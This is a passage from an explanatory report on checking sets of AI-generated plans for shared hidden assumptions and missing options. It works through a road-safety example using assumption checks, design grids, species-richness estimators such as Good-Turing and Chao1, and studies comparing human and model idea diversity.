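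Dewar and colleagues also distinguish "directed" assumptions, which a higher authority told the planners to make, from "elected" ones, which the planners chose. This is similar to the table's distinction between request and planner. They divide implicit assumptions into unrecognised and suppressed ones. The Army concept had a suppressed assumption that a separate Army would still exist in 15 years. Similarly, a city's traffic department might know that its plans depend on present traffic levels but prefer not to say so.

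Intelligence analysts use a shorter procedure called the key assumptions check. According to a summary of *A Tradecraft Primer*, the CIA's guide to such techniques, analysts review their current conclusion, write down all its premises, challenge each one, and keep only those that must be true. The guide's example is the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, DC, in which a check could have kept investigators from narrowing the suspect profile too soon, although the wrong assumption is easier to identify in hindsight.

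### Do these methods improve decisions?

There is little direct evidence that methods for finding shared assumptions work. Mason's support for the original approach came from a field study at one company, RMK Abrasives. Dewar and colleagues write that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, so they propose judging it by whether planners find it useful. They call their own method a success by that standard because Army planners had adopted it for doctrine and personnel. But planners might like a method because it organises their meetings, even if it misses the assumption that later ruins the plan. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know when a list of assumptions is complete.

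Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found little or no evidence on whether particular techniques correct the errors they are meant to correct. In the small sample of intelligence reports they read, only six of 29 CIA assessments clearly used a structured technique, and one of those centered on an assumptions check. Its analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each assumption, they weighed the evidence for and against it and considered what would follow if it was wrong.

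The assessments that didn't use structured techniques mostly predicted a single outcome. They expected things to go on much as before, and didn't state or question the assumptions behind that view. The traffic assumption is of the same kind. However, this comparison doesn't show that an assumptions check makes analysts more open-minded, because analysts who already doubted the consensus may have been more likely to run one. Artner and colleagues judged the quality of the reasoning, not whether the predictions came true.

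Doing this only as a formality might even do harm. Artner and colleagues cite studies in which a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group, didn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident in their preferred view. A council that quickly negates each row and declares itself satisfied could likewise become more confident without re-examining its assumptions.

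The reasons to use the table are therefore mostly its logic and how little time it takes. Eight assumptions and five plans make 40 cells, which a few people could probably fill in an afternoon.

### Extracting assumptions automatically

A language model could do some of this work. The most detailed test so far, *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026), is on computer code. It counts something as an implicit assumption if the request doesn't state it, the program behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the request but change the program's behavior. For example, a request for a login system might not specify how to store passwords. If the program protects them with MD5, a weak method, that choice is an implicit assumption.

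The definition applies well to plans. The first condition excludes whatever the request fixed, and the third is a mild form of the negation test. Wu follows the definition closely, prompting a model to list every decision in the code that the request didn't require and to name a realistic alternative to each. The model then turns the list into records, each with a category, a description and the alternatives.

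Wu tested the method on 180 programming tasks with vague requests. The reference lists for these tasks contain 676 assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task. The programs averaged only 11 lines, so a plan of several pages could easily contain dozens of assumptions.

The main score, F1, combines precision (P), the share of the extracted assumptions that match the reference list, with recall (R), the share of the reference list that the extractor finds:

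F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

A combination of two open-weight models achieved an F1 score of 0.816 out of 1. A score that high is easy to reach because an extracted assumption counts as a match if it belongs to the same category as one on the reference list, and there are only six categories. Four of them, including input validation and error handling, each occur in at least three-quarters of the tasks. An extractor that always named those four, without reading the code, would get an average of about 3.18 right per task. Its F1 would be 2 × 3.18 ÷ (4 + 3.76), or about 0.82.

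Wu's stricter score is more informative because it also requires the two descriptions to be similar enough to refer to the same decision. This requirement lowers the combination's F1 to 0.662. The strict score is somewhat uncertain too, since Wu measures similarity with embeddings, and the chosen threshold agreed with human judgment on only 24 of 30 pairs.

The wording of the prompt seems to matter. In early trials on 30 of the tasks, scored by category, asking for a list of assumptions gave an F1 of 0.41, and Wu's prompt gave 0.59. Asking which questions the model would want answered before it wrote the code gave only 0.37, because the questions were about what might matter instead of what the program did. Someone who wants to find the assumptions in a finished plan should probably ask about the decisions in it.

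Gaps in the extraction can make a shared assumption look as if only some plans need it. Suppose an extractor has a 75% chance of finding a given assumption in any plan that needs it, and that its misses are independent. It will list an assumption shared by all five plans for every one of them only 24% of the time (0.75⁵). This is why step 3 of the procedure is to ask about every cell. An assumption then needs to appear on only one of the five lists to get a row, and the chance of that is 99.9% (1 − 0.25⁵).

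Arguments are closer to plans than code is. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, use the example of an argument that you should take an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain. It relies on an unstated rule that people should take umbrellas when rain is forecast. Feng and Hunter give a language model a premise, a claim and the relation between them, and the model writes one or six linking steps. Other programs translate the premise, claim and linking steps into logic and check whether the claim now follows from the premise or contradicts it. They test the method on material from 112 short argumentative texts.

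A logic checker could be useful for plans because it doesn't fill gaps with background knowledge about traffic. It can't derive "cameras reduce deaths" from "cameras reduce deaths per kilometre" without a premise about the number of kilometres. However, Feng and Hunter loosen the logic by treating phrases as equivalent if their embeddings are similar enough, and "deaths per kilometre" might be close enough to "deaths" for the checker to accept the inference without that premise. Passing the check also shows only that the added premises are enough to support the claim, whereas the table records which premises the claim needs. Neither study included plans, so it's unclear how well these methods would work on them.

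### Defaults that several models share

Collecting plans from several companies' models may not avoid shared assumptions in business strategy, where the models often seem to lean the same way. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested models on seven common dilemmas, including whether to use technology to replace workers or to help them. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the study covered seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and 15,000 simulations in which a model had to choose between two options.

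The models mostly chose to help workers, make distinctive products instead of standard ones, and favour the long term over the short term. Their choices should have varied more if they had been responding to each company's situation. University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* found that adding detailed company descriptions reduced these preferences only modestly, and that rewording the prompt also had little effect.

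According to *The Wrong Question*, from the business newsletter The Profit Elevator, reversing the order of the options changed the advice on some questions but not the overall conclusion. A similar test would be more reliable if it presented the options in both orders, because a model may partly be choosing by position. The newsletter also reports that DeepSeek's latest model was an exception to the general agreement, favoring competition with rivals when the others favored cooperation.

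These results are about choices between given options, not sets of plans. A model that prefers helping workers to replacing them might still include an automation plan if someone asked it for five plans. A preference also differs from an assumption. The preference for helping workers might rest on an assumption, such as that a person with an AI tool does better work than the tool alone, but it might also be good advice for most companies.

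*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) is a little closer to the case of a plan set because it includes open-ended requests for recommendations, such as what to study or invest in. Without being given any options, the models repeatedly put AI first. But ranking AI first doesn't mean that every recommendation on the list depends on it. Both studies give a council reason to check for shared assumptions even when its plans come from different models, but neither shows how often it would find one.

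### When the extractor makes the same assumption

The main weakness of automatic extraction is that the extractor may share the planner's unstated assumptions, such as stable traffic. It then misses the same assumption in all five plans, so its misses are not independent and the 99.9% from the earlier calculation no longer applies.

A test can easily hide this problem. GPT-4o wrote Wu's reference lists and also scored highest against them, with a strict F1 of 0.806, compared with 0.654 for the best other single model. Wu warns about this and relies mainly on the other models' results, but those still measure how well the models reproduce GPT-4o's lists. Two developers checked the 111 assumptions listed for 30 of the tasks, removing two as invalid and adding none. If an extractor found a real assumption that GPT-4o had overlooked, the scoring would probably count it as a mistake.

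Using another company's model as the extractor may help somewhat, but the strategy study suggests that its defaults could be similar. People from outside the project are probably a better choice, especially people from different professions, since the public comments in DOCKETBench show how much concerns differ between professional groups. A bus operator or an insurer might ask about traffic growth straight away.

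For a numerical goal, there is also a more mechanical check, which is to write the goal as a product:

road deaths = kilometres driven × crashes per kilometre × deaths per crash

This is true by definition, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing what the plans leave unstated. None of the five plans changes the first factor, so all of them take it as given. The method won't work for a goal like "a more attractive city centre". Each factor can also contain further unstated assumptions, such as which roads count as part of the city.

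Researchers could test an extractor by writing sets of plans that share a known assumption and counting how often the extractor finds it. But they could only include assumptions they were aware of, so the extractor would probably do better in the test than in practice.

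## Estimating how much of the option space is covered

As the table of assumptions showed, none of the five road-deaths plans reduces driving, and they may miss other approaches too. Coverage is the share of the option space that a plan set contains. Calculating it requires the total number of options, but nobody has a complete list of ways to cut road deaths. Evaluators use one of three substitutes for that total, and the result depends heavily on which they choose.

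| Method | What stands in for the whole | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference list | Options that people have already written down | Options nobody recorded |
| Grid of design choices | Every combination of the chosen features | Options that differ in some other feature |
| Repeated sampling | Everything this planner would eventually produce | Options this planner never produces |

### Comparing with a human list

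Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison with a human list in *Beyond Accuracy*, using 80 problems from American mathematics competitions. They collected human solutions from Art of Problem Solving, an online community, and sorted them into 217 strategy families, or 2.7 per problem. Two solutions belong to the same family if they rely on the same decisive step.

For example, one problem asks how many different towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One strategy for finding the answer, 1,260, is to count the ways to stack all nine cubes, because each tower of eight corresponds to exactly one stack of nine. Another is to add up three cases, one for each colour of leftover cube.

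Yang and colleagues gave four models each problem with two prompts, one requesting a single solution and the other requesting several. With the first prompt, the models solved 95% to 100% of the problems. The table shows how many distinct valid strategies the models produced with the second.

| Model | Distinct valid strategies | On the human list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 150 (69%) | 34 |
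| DeepSeek V3.2 | 152 | 128 (59%) | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 130 (60%) | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 100 (46%) | 10 |
| All four together | 225 | 175 (81%) | 50 |

A model that can solve nearly every problem may therefore still miss a third to a half of the recorded ways to solve them. Together, the models found 97% of the human strategies in algebra but only 72% in geometry.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the individual models, because the human list pools the work of a whole community while each model gave one reply per problem. To see how much extra replies would help, Yang and colleagues ran the test twice more on 20 of the problems. Summed across the four models, the number of strategies rose from 144 to 167 after the first extra run and to 177 after the second. A graph of such totals is called a saturation curve, and it flattens when further attempts mostly repeat earlier ones.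 After all three runs, the strongest model, Gemini, had found 39 of the 55 human strategies for those problems, or 71%.

The labels also contain some errors. Two models matched each solution to the list, and people settled the disagreements. When people rechecked a sample of labels on which the two models had agreed, they chose the same strategy 85% of the time. The difference between 151 and 152 strategies is therefore meaningless, but the difference between 110 and 184 is probably real.

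### What the novel strategies imply

The 50 strategies that were not on the human list are valid, so the list is incomplete. In one problem, someone starts at 0 and moves one step up or down after each of eight coin tosses, and the question is how likely they are to reach 4 at some point. The four strategies on the human list all count the successful paths more or less directly. Gemini instead used the reflection principle, a standard tool in probability that pairs each path that reaches 4 but ends below it with a path that ends above it. The list therefore lacks even some well-known methods.

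Adding the 50 novel strategies brings the list to 267. The four models together cover 84% of this longer list, and the human solutions cover 81%. Gemini alone still covers only 69%. The pooled models therefore look slightly more thorough than people if the list includes the strategies the models discovered, and less thorough if it doesn't.

The longer list also omits any strategy that both the people and the models missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing the animals from one catch, then counting how many turn up in a second. If we treat the human and model strategies as two independent catches, the estimated total is 217 × 225 ÷ 175, or 279, which would leave 12 strategies that neither group found. The true number is probably higher. Yang and colleagues point out that the models may have seen the human solutions in training, and obvious strategies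 are likely to appear in both collections anyway. Both would increase the overlap and so lower the estimate.

A city has no equivalent of this online community, but it could start from a published list of safety measures. Such lists can be narrow for reasons unrelated to the city's decision. *Cost-effectiveness of strategies to prevent road traffic injuries*, an analysis from a World Health Organization programme, evaluates 13 measures and combinations of measures. It mostly covers ways to change people's behaviour before a crash, because good evidence was available for those. If a council used these 13 as its reference list, cameras and patrols would count towards coverage, but rebuilt junctions and faster ambulances would not. The council should therefore describe its result as a share of the listed options, and read any plan that isn't on the list before dismissing it.

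### A grid of design choices

A council can also generate the option space instead of collecting it. Fritz Zwicky, an astrophysicist at Caltech, promoted a method for this, morphological analysis, from the 1940s until his death in 1974. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002) describes a grid much like a behaviour space, with one cell for every combination of values on the chosen dimensions. The analyst then removes the cells that contain two incompatible values.

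A small grid for road deaths might sort plans by what they change and how the city makes the change. Letters mark the cells that the five plans fill, and the other cells contain examples of what could go there.

| What changes | Rules and penalties | Prices | Building | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much people drive | Car-free centre | Congestion charge | Homes near jobs | More buses |
| How often road users collide | Ban on turns at busy junctions | Insurance discounts for careful drivers | D | Driver training |
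| How badly a crash hurts people | A, B, C | Grants for safer cars | Softer roadside barriers | Free child seats |
| What happens to the injured | First-aid test for a driving licence | Subsidised crash alerts | New ambulance station | E |

The plans fill three of the 16 cells, so they cover 19% of the grid. The empty top row is more useful than the percentage because it shows that the set leaves out a category of plans.

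### Who chooses the dimensions?

The top row exists only because someone thought a plan could change the amount of driving. Road-safety researchers often use a different grid, the Haddon matrix. *A life course approach to injury prevention* explains that William Haddon combined the time before, during and after the event with three kinds of factor, which for a car crash are the person, the vehicle and the environment. The five plans fill three of the nine cells. Cameras and patrols act on people before a crash, rebuilt junctions change the environment before it, and ambulances are part of the environment after it.

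A planner looking at the empty cells of the Haddon matrix would think of seat belts, airbags and first-aid training, but probably not of reducing car trips. Better bus services would arguably belong in the same cell as the rebuilt junctions, and that cell is already filled. In the version used for the World Health Organization analysis, the cell lists road design, road layout, speed limits and pedestrian facilities, but not how much people drive. A planner could therefore fill all nine cells and still miss reducing car trips, the option this city's plan set lacks.

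Ritchey calls identifying the dimensions the first problem in an analysis. Analysts studying Sweden's bomb shelters after the Cold War considered technical, financial, political and ethical issues together. Derakhshani, Sadeghi-Bazarghani and colleagues (2019) worked more systematically in *Extending classic Haddon's matrix for road safety promotion*. They extracted 467 factors from 57 articles on road injuries, merged them into 76, and used the opinions of six national experts to extend the matrix. This is better than leaving the choice to one official, but people from outside the field may think of things that its experts overlook.

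The percentage also depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose the council adds a third, the body responsible, with four values: the police, the roads department, the transport agency and the health service. The grid now has 64 cells. If the police can't carry out building work, four of those are ruled out, leaving 60. The five plans still fill three cells, so their coverage falls from 19% to 5% although the plans haven't changed. Percentages from different grids are not comparable. Even within one grid, a first-aid test counts as much as a congestion charge.

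Grids quickly become too large to read. A simplified version of the Swedish grid had six dimensions and 2,304 cells, and the original had ten dimensions and more than 500,000 cells. Ritchey therefore checks pairs of values instead of whole cells. For example, if everyone gets a shelter of the same quality, no region can have priority, which rules out every cell that combines those two values. The grid with 2,304 cells has only 201 pairs to check.

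Ritchey also advises against removing options on political or ethical grounds at this stage. If the council deletes the congestion charge because drivers would object, coverage rises from 3/16 to 3/15, and nobody will look at that option again.

### Counting the kinds that appear only once

In repeated sampling, an evaluator sends the same request many times, sorts the plans into kinds and uses the rare kinds to estimate how many other kinds have not appeared yet. This requires no list or grid. The method comes from ecology and related fields. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) mentions applications to alpine plants, butterflies, wartime code-breaking and the number of words Shakespeare knew.

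Suppose the city's AI system writes 20 plans, which fall into six kinds:

- speed enforcement: 9
- rebuilt junctions: 6
- faster ambulances: 2
- vehicle inspections: 1
- street lighting: 1
- an information campaign: 1

A council member who reads these plans in random order will, on average, have seen 3.0 kinds after five plans, 4.3 after ten, 5.2 after 15 and all six after 20. The saturation curve is flattening but still rising, as is typical for AI-generated ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a language-model agent repeated itself more and more as it produced research ideas, so the additional ideas were mainly duplicates.

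The last step of the curve can be calculated exactly. The 20th plan adds a new kind only if it is the sole example of its kind. Three of the 20 plans are, so the chance is 3/20, or 0.15. The Good-Turing estimate uses the same figure as the probability that the next plan, the 21st, will belong to a new kind:

covered probability = 1 − f₁ ÷ n = 1 − 3/20 = 0.85

Here n is the number of plans and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. By this estimate, about 85% of further plans would belong to one of the six kinds already seen.

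There are several ways to get from this to the total number of kinds. John Darroch and Douglas Ratcliff suggested dividing the number of observed kinds by the covered probability:

number of kinds = 6 ÷ 0.85 = 7.1

Another common estimator, Chao1, also uses f₂, the number of kinds that appear exactly twice:

number of kinds = 6 + (n − 1)/n × f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂) = 6 + 0.95 × 9/2 = 10.3

So the same 20 plans suggest that the system has either about one more kind to offer or about four.

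### Covered probability and covered kinds

The two totals differ because dividing by 0.85 assumes that all kinds are equally common. If they were, six kinds with 85% of the probability would also be 85% of the kinds. But the system proposes enforcement nine times as often as street lighting, and the kinds it hasn't produced yet are probably rare too. The remaining 15% of the probability could belong to a single kind, which would mean the council has seen six kinds out of seven, or to 15 kinds with 1% each, which would mean it has seen six out of 21, or 29%.

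*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these estimators on a much larger scale to fuzzing, a software testing method in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to find ones that crash another program. Each path an input takes through the code counts as a kind. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image library, 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about seven in a million, and the covered probability was above 99.999%. Yet by the Chao1 estimate, the fuzzer had found only 78% of the reachable paths.

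A council can use the covered probability to decide whether to ask the system for one more plan. To find out how many ideas it hasn't seen, it needs the total number of kinds, which is much harder to estimate. In Böhme's example, Chao1 implied a total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours but only 5,408 after a week, when the fuzzer had found 5,392.

With only 20 plans, one more plan can change the estimate greatly. Chao1 falls from 10.3 to 7.0 if the 21st plan is another one about street lighting, and rises to 14.6 if it is a new kind of plan. Sorting mistakes have a similar effect, because a judge that wrongly separates one camera plan from the other camera plans adds a kind that appears only once.

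The estimators also assume that plans are drawn independently, but plans from the same reply are not independent. The evaluator therefore has to send the request from scratch for each plan and take only one plan from each reply.

### Tests on language models

McCabe and colleagues tested such corrections on five fairly small language models and four sets of questions. They define coverage as the share of possible kinds that a sample contains, but they estimate it with the Good-Turing formula, which measures probability. The test is still informative because it compares predictions from ten answers with the actual results from 100.

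The researchers estimated the semantic entropy of a model's answers instead of checking the number of kinds directly, since nobody knows how many kinds of answer a model could give. They made the estimate from ten answers, first without any correction and then with a correction for unseen kinds. Their preferred correction uses the larger of the Good-Turing total and a figure based on how strongly the answers entail one another. For every model and every set of questions, it brought the estimate closer to the entropy of 100 answers. One set is the most similar to a request for plans because its questions have several right answers, such as naming a continent. On that set, the average squared error for the Mistral model fell from 1.71 to 0.71.

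So the rare kinds in a small sample contain information about what a larger sample would include, but the estimates can be badly wrong for individual questions. In three cases, a model gave only two kinds of answer in 100 attempts, and the rare one happened to appear among the first ten. Even with all 100 answers, the corrected entropy was about ten times too high. The Good-Turing total is also undefined when every answer is of a different kind, because the covered probability is then 0. A council would hope to get five entirely different plans, but the total can't be calculated in that case.

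Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used far more data. They asked each of several models 30,000 times for 20 theorems and applied a smoothed version of the Good-Turing method. GPT-3.5 named more different theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189).

To test the method, the researchers hid some of the answers and predicted how many theorems would appear only in the hidden part. The predictions were close even when the hidden part was three times as large as the visible part. But the estimated totals are for 100 times as many further answers as the researchers collected, and the test did not cover predictions that far ahead.

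### Options that the planner never produces

Each of these estimates applies only to one model with one prompt and one set of sampling settings. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions and a higher temperature raised both the number of theorems the models named and the estimated total.

The estimated number of ideas a model can produce also depends on the prompt. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) had GPT-4 invent products for college students and estimated how many unique ideas it could produce. The estimate was about 3,700 with a basic prompt and about 4,700 with a prompt that told the model to list short ideas, then make them bolder and more different, and only then describe them. Neither total is very reliable, because the model could see its earlier ideas and the researchers treated any two ideas with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 as identical.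 But both prompts used the same model, so the extra thousand ideas came from the change in prompt. Meincke and colleagues state that they can't estimate the total number of ideas in a space, only the number that a particular technique can find. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzing, where the estimates hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

Suppose the city's AI system would propose reducing car trips once in every 1,000 plans. A sample of 1,000 plans would then have a 63% chance of including the idea. If the system never proposes it, no sample will include it, however large. As the sample grows, every kind of plan the system does produce will eventually appear more than once, so f₁ will fall to 0. The covered probability will then be 1, both estimates of the number of kinds will equal the number already seen, and the saturation curve will be flat, all of which would suggest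 that nothing is missing.

A narrow system can score better than a varied one. A system that writes 20 camera plans has no kind that appears only once, so its covered probability is 1, compared with 0.85 for the system that produced six kinds. Its score is higher because covered probability is measured against the kinds of plan the system itself would propose, and this system proposes only camera plans.

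McCabe and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer each of their questions that had several correct answers 100 times, and a person counted the different answers. The number of different answers the model gave to a question had little relation to the number of correct ones. Finding options outside a planner's range requires information from another source. Yang and colleagues could tell that Gemini still lacked 16 of the 55 human strategies after three runs only because they had a list of strategies that Gemini hadn't written.

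## Finding options that every plan leaves out

People are the obvious source of options that an AI system never proposes, but they also overlook options they aren't shown, and a tidy list of plans can make them overlook more.

### What people don't notice

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into categories. In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of their 1978 paper), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a fault tree is missing categories. Their diagram showed why a car might fail to start. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), the full version had six categories (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief), plus "all other problems". Some students saw the full version, while others saw one with three of the six categories missing. The researchers warned all the students that the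 categories probably didn't cover everything. Each student then estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged in each category.

| Group | Missing from the diagram | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | Nothing | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
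| 13 mechanics | Nothing | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column is the total share of failures that people who saw the full diagram assigned to the missing categories and to "all other problems". In the first group of students with a shortened diagram, 39 of every 100 failures should have moved to "all other problems", but only about six did. The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved about 15 of the 38 that should have moved. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, but the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing.

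A note under the five road-deaths plans saying that other approaches exist would therefore probably not help much, since the students had such a warning. The duplicate plans could add to the problem. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a category seemed more important when the diagram split it into two branches, so three enforcement plans may make enforcement look like the main answer to road deaths.

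It is less clear why people miss the gaps. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations: the missing causes don't come to mind, people are unsure what "other" includes, or they trust the diagram to be reasonably complete. If trust is part of the reason, a council that regards its AI system as an expert may be especially likely to overlook a missing plan.

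People who start with a blank page also miss many options. Gettys (1983), in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, complained that decision theorists usually start with a problem whose options are already known. The best option on such a list can still be a poor one. His laboratory at the University of Oklahoma studied how people come up with options.

In one experiment in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could keep attracting good graduate students. The students had unlimited time, and when they said they had run out of ideas, the experimenter asked them to continue. They then had at least another week to write down anything else that occurred to them. The average student listed 26 different actions, about 14% of the 180 on the pooled list, and the average action occurred to fewer than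 two of the 12 students. The extra week added only about two actions per student.

These students did comparatively well. In earlier experiments with a different problem, students listed 12 actions on average, and offering them substantial sums of money didn't improve their performance. The laboratory's later publications on the subject include *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987).

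The graduate students mostly missed specific actions rather than whole categories. Nine of the 12 made at least one suggestion even in the least popular category, improving life outside the university. Ten suggested the highest-rated action, giving students more money. But Engelmann and Gettys built the categories from the students' own answers, so a category that nobody thought of could not appear.

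People forget goals as well as options. In 2008, Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney reported experiments in which people listed their objectives for an important decision, then saw a longer list and marked the ones that mattered to them. People had left nearly half of the objectives they marked off their own lists, and they considered the missing ones almost as important as the ones they had listed. A council that forgets one of its goals is unlikely to notice that no plan serves that goal.

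### Arguments that models leave out

The most detailed comparison of what people and models leave out is about opinions. For *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,039 essays from 195 *New York Times* debates, where several invited writers answered the same question. They gave the questions to five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax families. A judge model then extracted each essay's main argument and decided which arguments substantially overlapped. On a test of 100 pairs, the judge model agreed with each of two researchers 93% of the time.

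Their main measure is the unique rate, the share of arguments that match no other argument in a sample from the same group:

unique rate = average of C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) ÷ C(n − 1, m − 1) over all n items

Here n is the size of the group, m is the size of the sample, and d is the number of other items in the group that an item matches. The fraction is the chance that a random sample containing the item contains none of its matches.

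In the road-deaths set, A, B and C all match one another, while D and E match no other plan. If A is in a sample of two, the chance that the other plan doesn't match it is 2/4, and the same is true for B and C. For D and E the chance is 1, so the unique rate is (3 × 0.5 + 2) ÷ 5, or 0.7. The rate falls to 0.5 for samples of three and 0.4 for all five plans, because a plan is more likely to have a match in a larger sample. Unique rates can therefore be compared between groups only at the same sample size.

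A group with a low unique rate can still contain more than one idea. If we added a copy of D and a copy of E, every plan would have a match and the unique rate for the whole set would be 0, but the set would still contain three approaches.

Kim and colleagues found that 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. The gap is probably wider because newspaper editors tend to invite writers who disagree with each other, and because the researchers reduced each model's answers to one representative argument, which leaves out its rarer ones. But those choices alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The models also repeated each other more than people did in six recent *Boston Review* forums, which the models were less likely to have seen in training.

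The researchers then asked each model for a set of essays that differed as widely as possible. The unique rate rose to 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, well above the human rate. Yet Gemini recovered only 55% of the distinct human arguments, and Claude, with a unique rate of 58%, recovered 50%. A model can therefore produce very varied essays and still miss nearly half of the arguments people make.

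Pooling all five models raised the share of human arguments recovered to 73.9%. The pool recovered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. These figures imply that about four-fifths of the human arguments were each made by only one person, including nearly all of those the models missed.

In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models first gave the answer that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers took the same position. When prompted for variety, four of the models also produced an argument for more hand washing, as one of the writers had. Only one model produced another writer's point, that religious purification is a search for the sacred and not just a neurosis.

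The models also produced arguments that none of the writers had made, for example that Americans are careful about hygiene at home but careless in public. When the models were prompted for variety, between 40% and 52% of each model's arguments in the newspaper debates matched none of the writers' arguments. Each debate had only about five writers, so a sixth would probably have made some of these arguments.

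The 50% to 55% figure describes arguments, so it does not estimate how many reasonable plans a model would find. An essay can defend a view without explaining how anyone would act on it, and a newspaper may value a writer for an unusual angle. A road-safety plan has to fit a budget and save lives, which probably makes different people's plans more alike. The results still give a council reason to request variety, pool several models, and expect the remaining gaps to include ideas that only one person would think of.

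### Research ideas and their quality

Research proposals are more like plans because they have a goal and a method. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them propose new research. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with papers that researchers published in 2026. A judge model compared each paper with the most similar proposals on five points: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Rarer matches counted more.

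By this score, the human papers matched one another only 11% to 14% of the time, depending on the area. The models' proposals matched the human papers roughly 2% of the time, or 18% of the human level. The models did better at matching the papers' citations, reaching 26% of the human level. Researchers writing in 2026 also knew about that year's events, which the 2025 literature couldn't include. However, models whose training may have included some of the 2026 papers did no better than models trained earlier.

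The models' proposals matched human papers more often on the problem to study than on how to study it. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was assigned a topic within automated research, its proposals shared a problem with 3.4% of the human papers but an approach with only 0.4%. Other human papers shared a problem with 19% and an approach with 4.5%. One shared problem was that some large models lose time fetching parts of themselves from slower memory. The human researchers trained the model to reuse parts it had just fetched, while an AI proposal was to leave the model unchanged and predict which parts it would need next. An AI system might similarly recognise that people drive too much and propose a car-sharing app, but leave out the option of moving homes closer to jobs.

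Zhong and colleagues also asked 11 experienced reviewers to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely each of 96 proposals and 96 human papers was to succeed. The reviewers did not know which were which.

| Expected success | Has a counterpart on the other side | No counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 69.0 | 72.4 |
| AI proposals | 54.2 | 46.6 |

The human ideas that the models missed were apparently as promising as the ones they found, while the ideas that only the models proposed were weaker. The comparison may favour the papers, since researchers often abandon ideas that don't work before publishing. Reviewers also identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so the blinding was imperfect.

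### What widened the range of product ideas

The ideas that a model misses are not always good. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared 200 ideas from MBA students with 200 from GPT-4 for products that would suit college students and cost no more than $50. People in the target market preferred GPT-4's ideas on average, and 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas were GPT-4's. Student ideas that were farther from anything GPT-4 had proposed also tended to be less popular, with willingness to buy falling by about three percentage points for each additional 0.1 of cosine distance.

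The students' ideas were a random selection from a class exercise, whereas the research papers contained ideas that their authors had already questioned and kept. A public consultation about road deaths would probably be more like the class exercise, so the council should expect many weak suggestions. That wouldn't mean all the unusual ones were weak, since five of the 40 best product ideas came from students.

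Terwiesch and colleagues tested ways to make a model's ideas more varied, mostly with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They measured variety as the average cosine distance between ideas in a set of 100.

| Source of the ideas | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
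| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o drafting ideas, then making them more different | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o with a plain request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o making each idea bolder, twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o giving one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

The most successful methods gave the model a different starting point each time, such as a persona (a nursing student who works night shifts) or a constraint (the product must fold flat to fit in an envelope). Sonnets also changed the starting point, but they had nothing to do with products and made little difference. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because many of the ideas shared the same features, such as added scents.

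Separate sessions did worst, but estimating how many more kinds of plan the system would produce requires a fresh session for every plan. A council looking for missing options should therefore keep the earlier plans in the conversation and use separate sessions only for that estimate.

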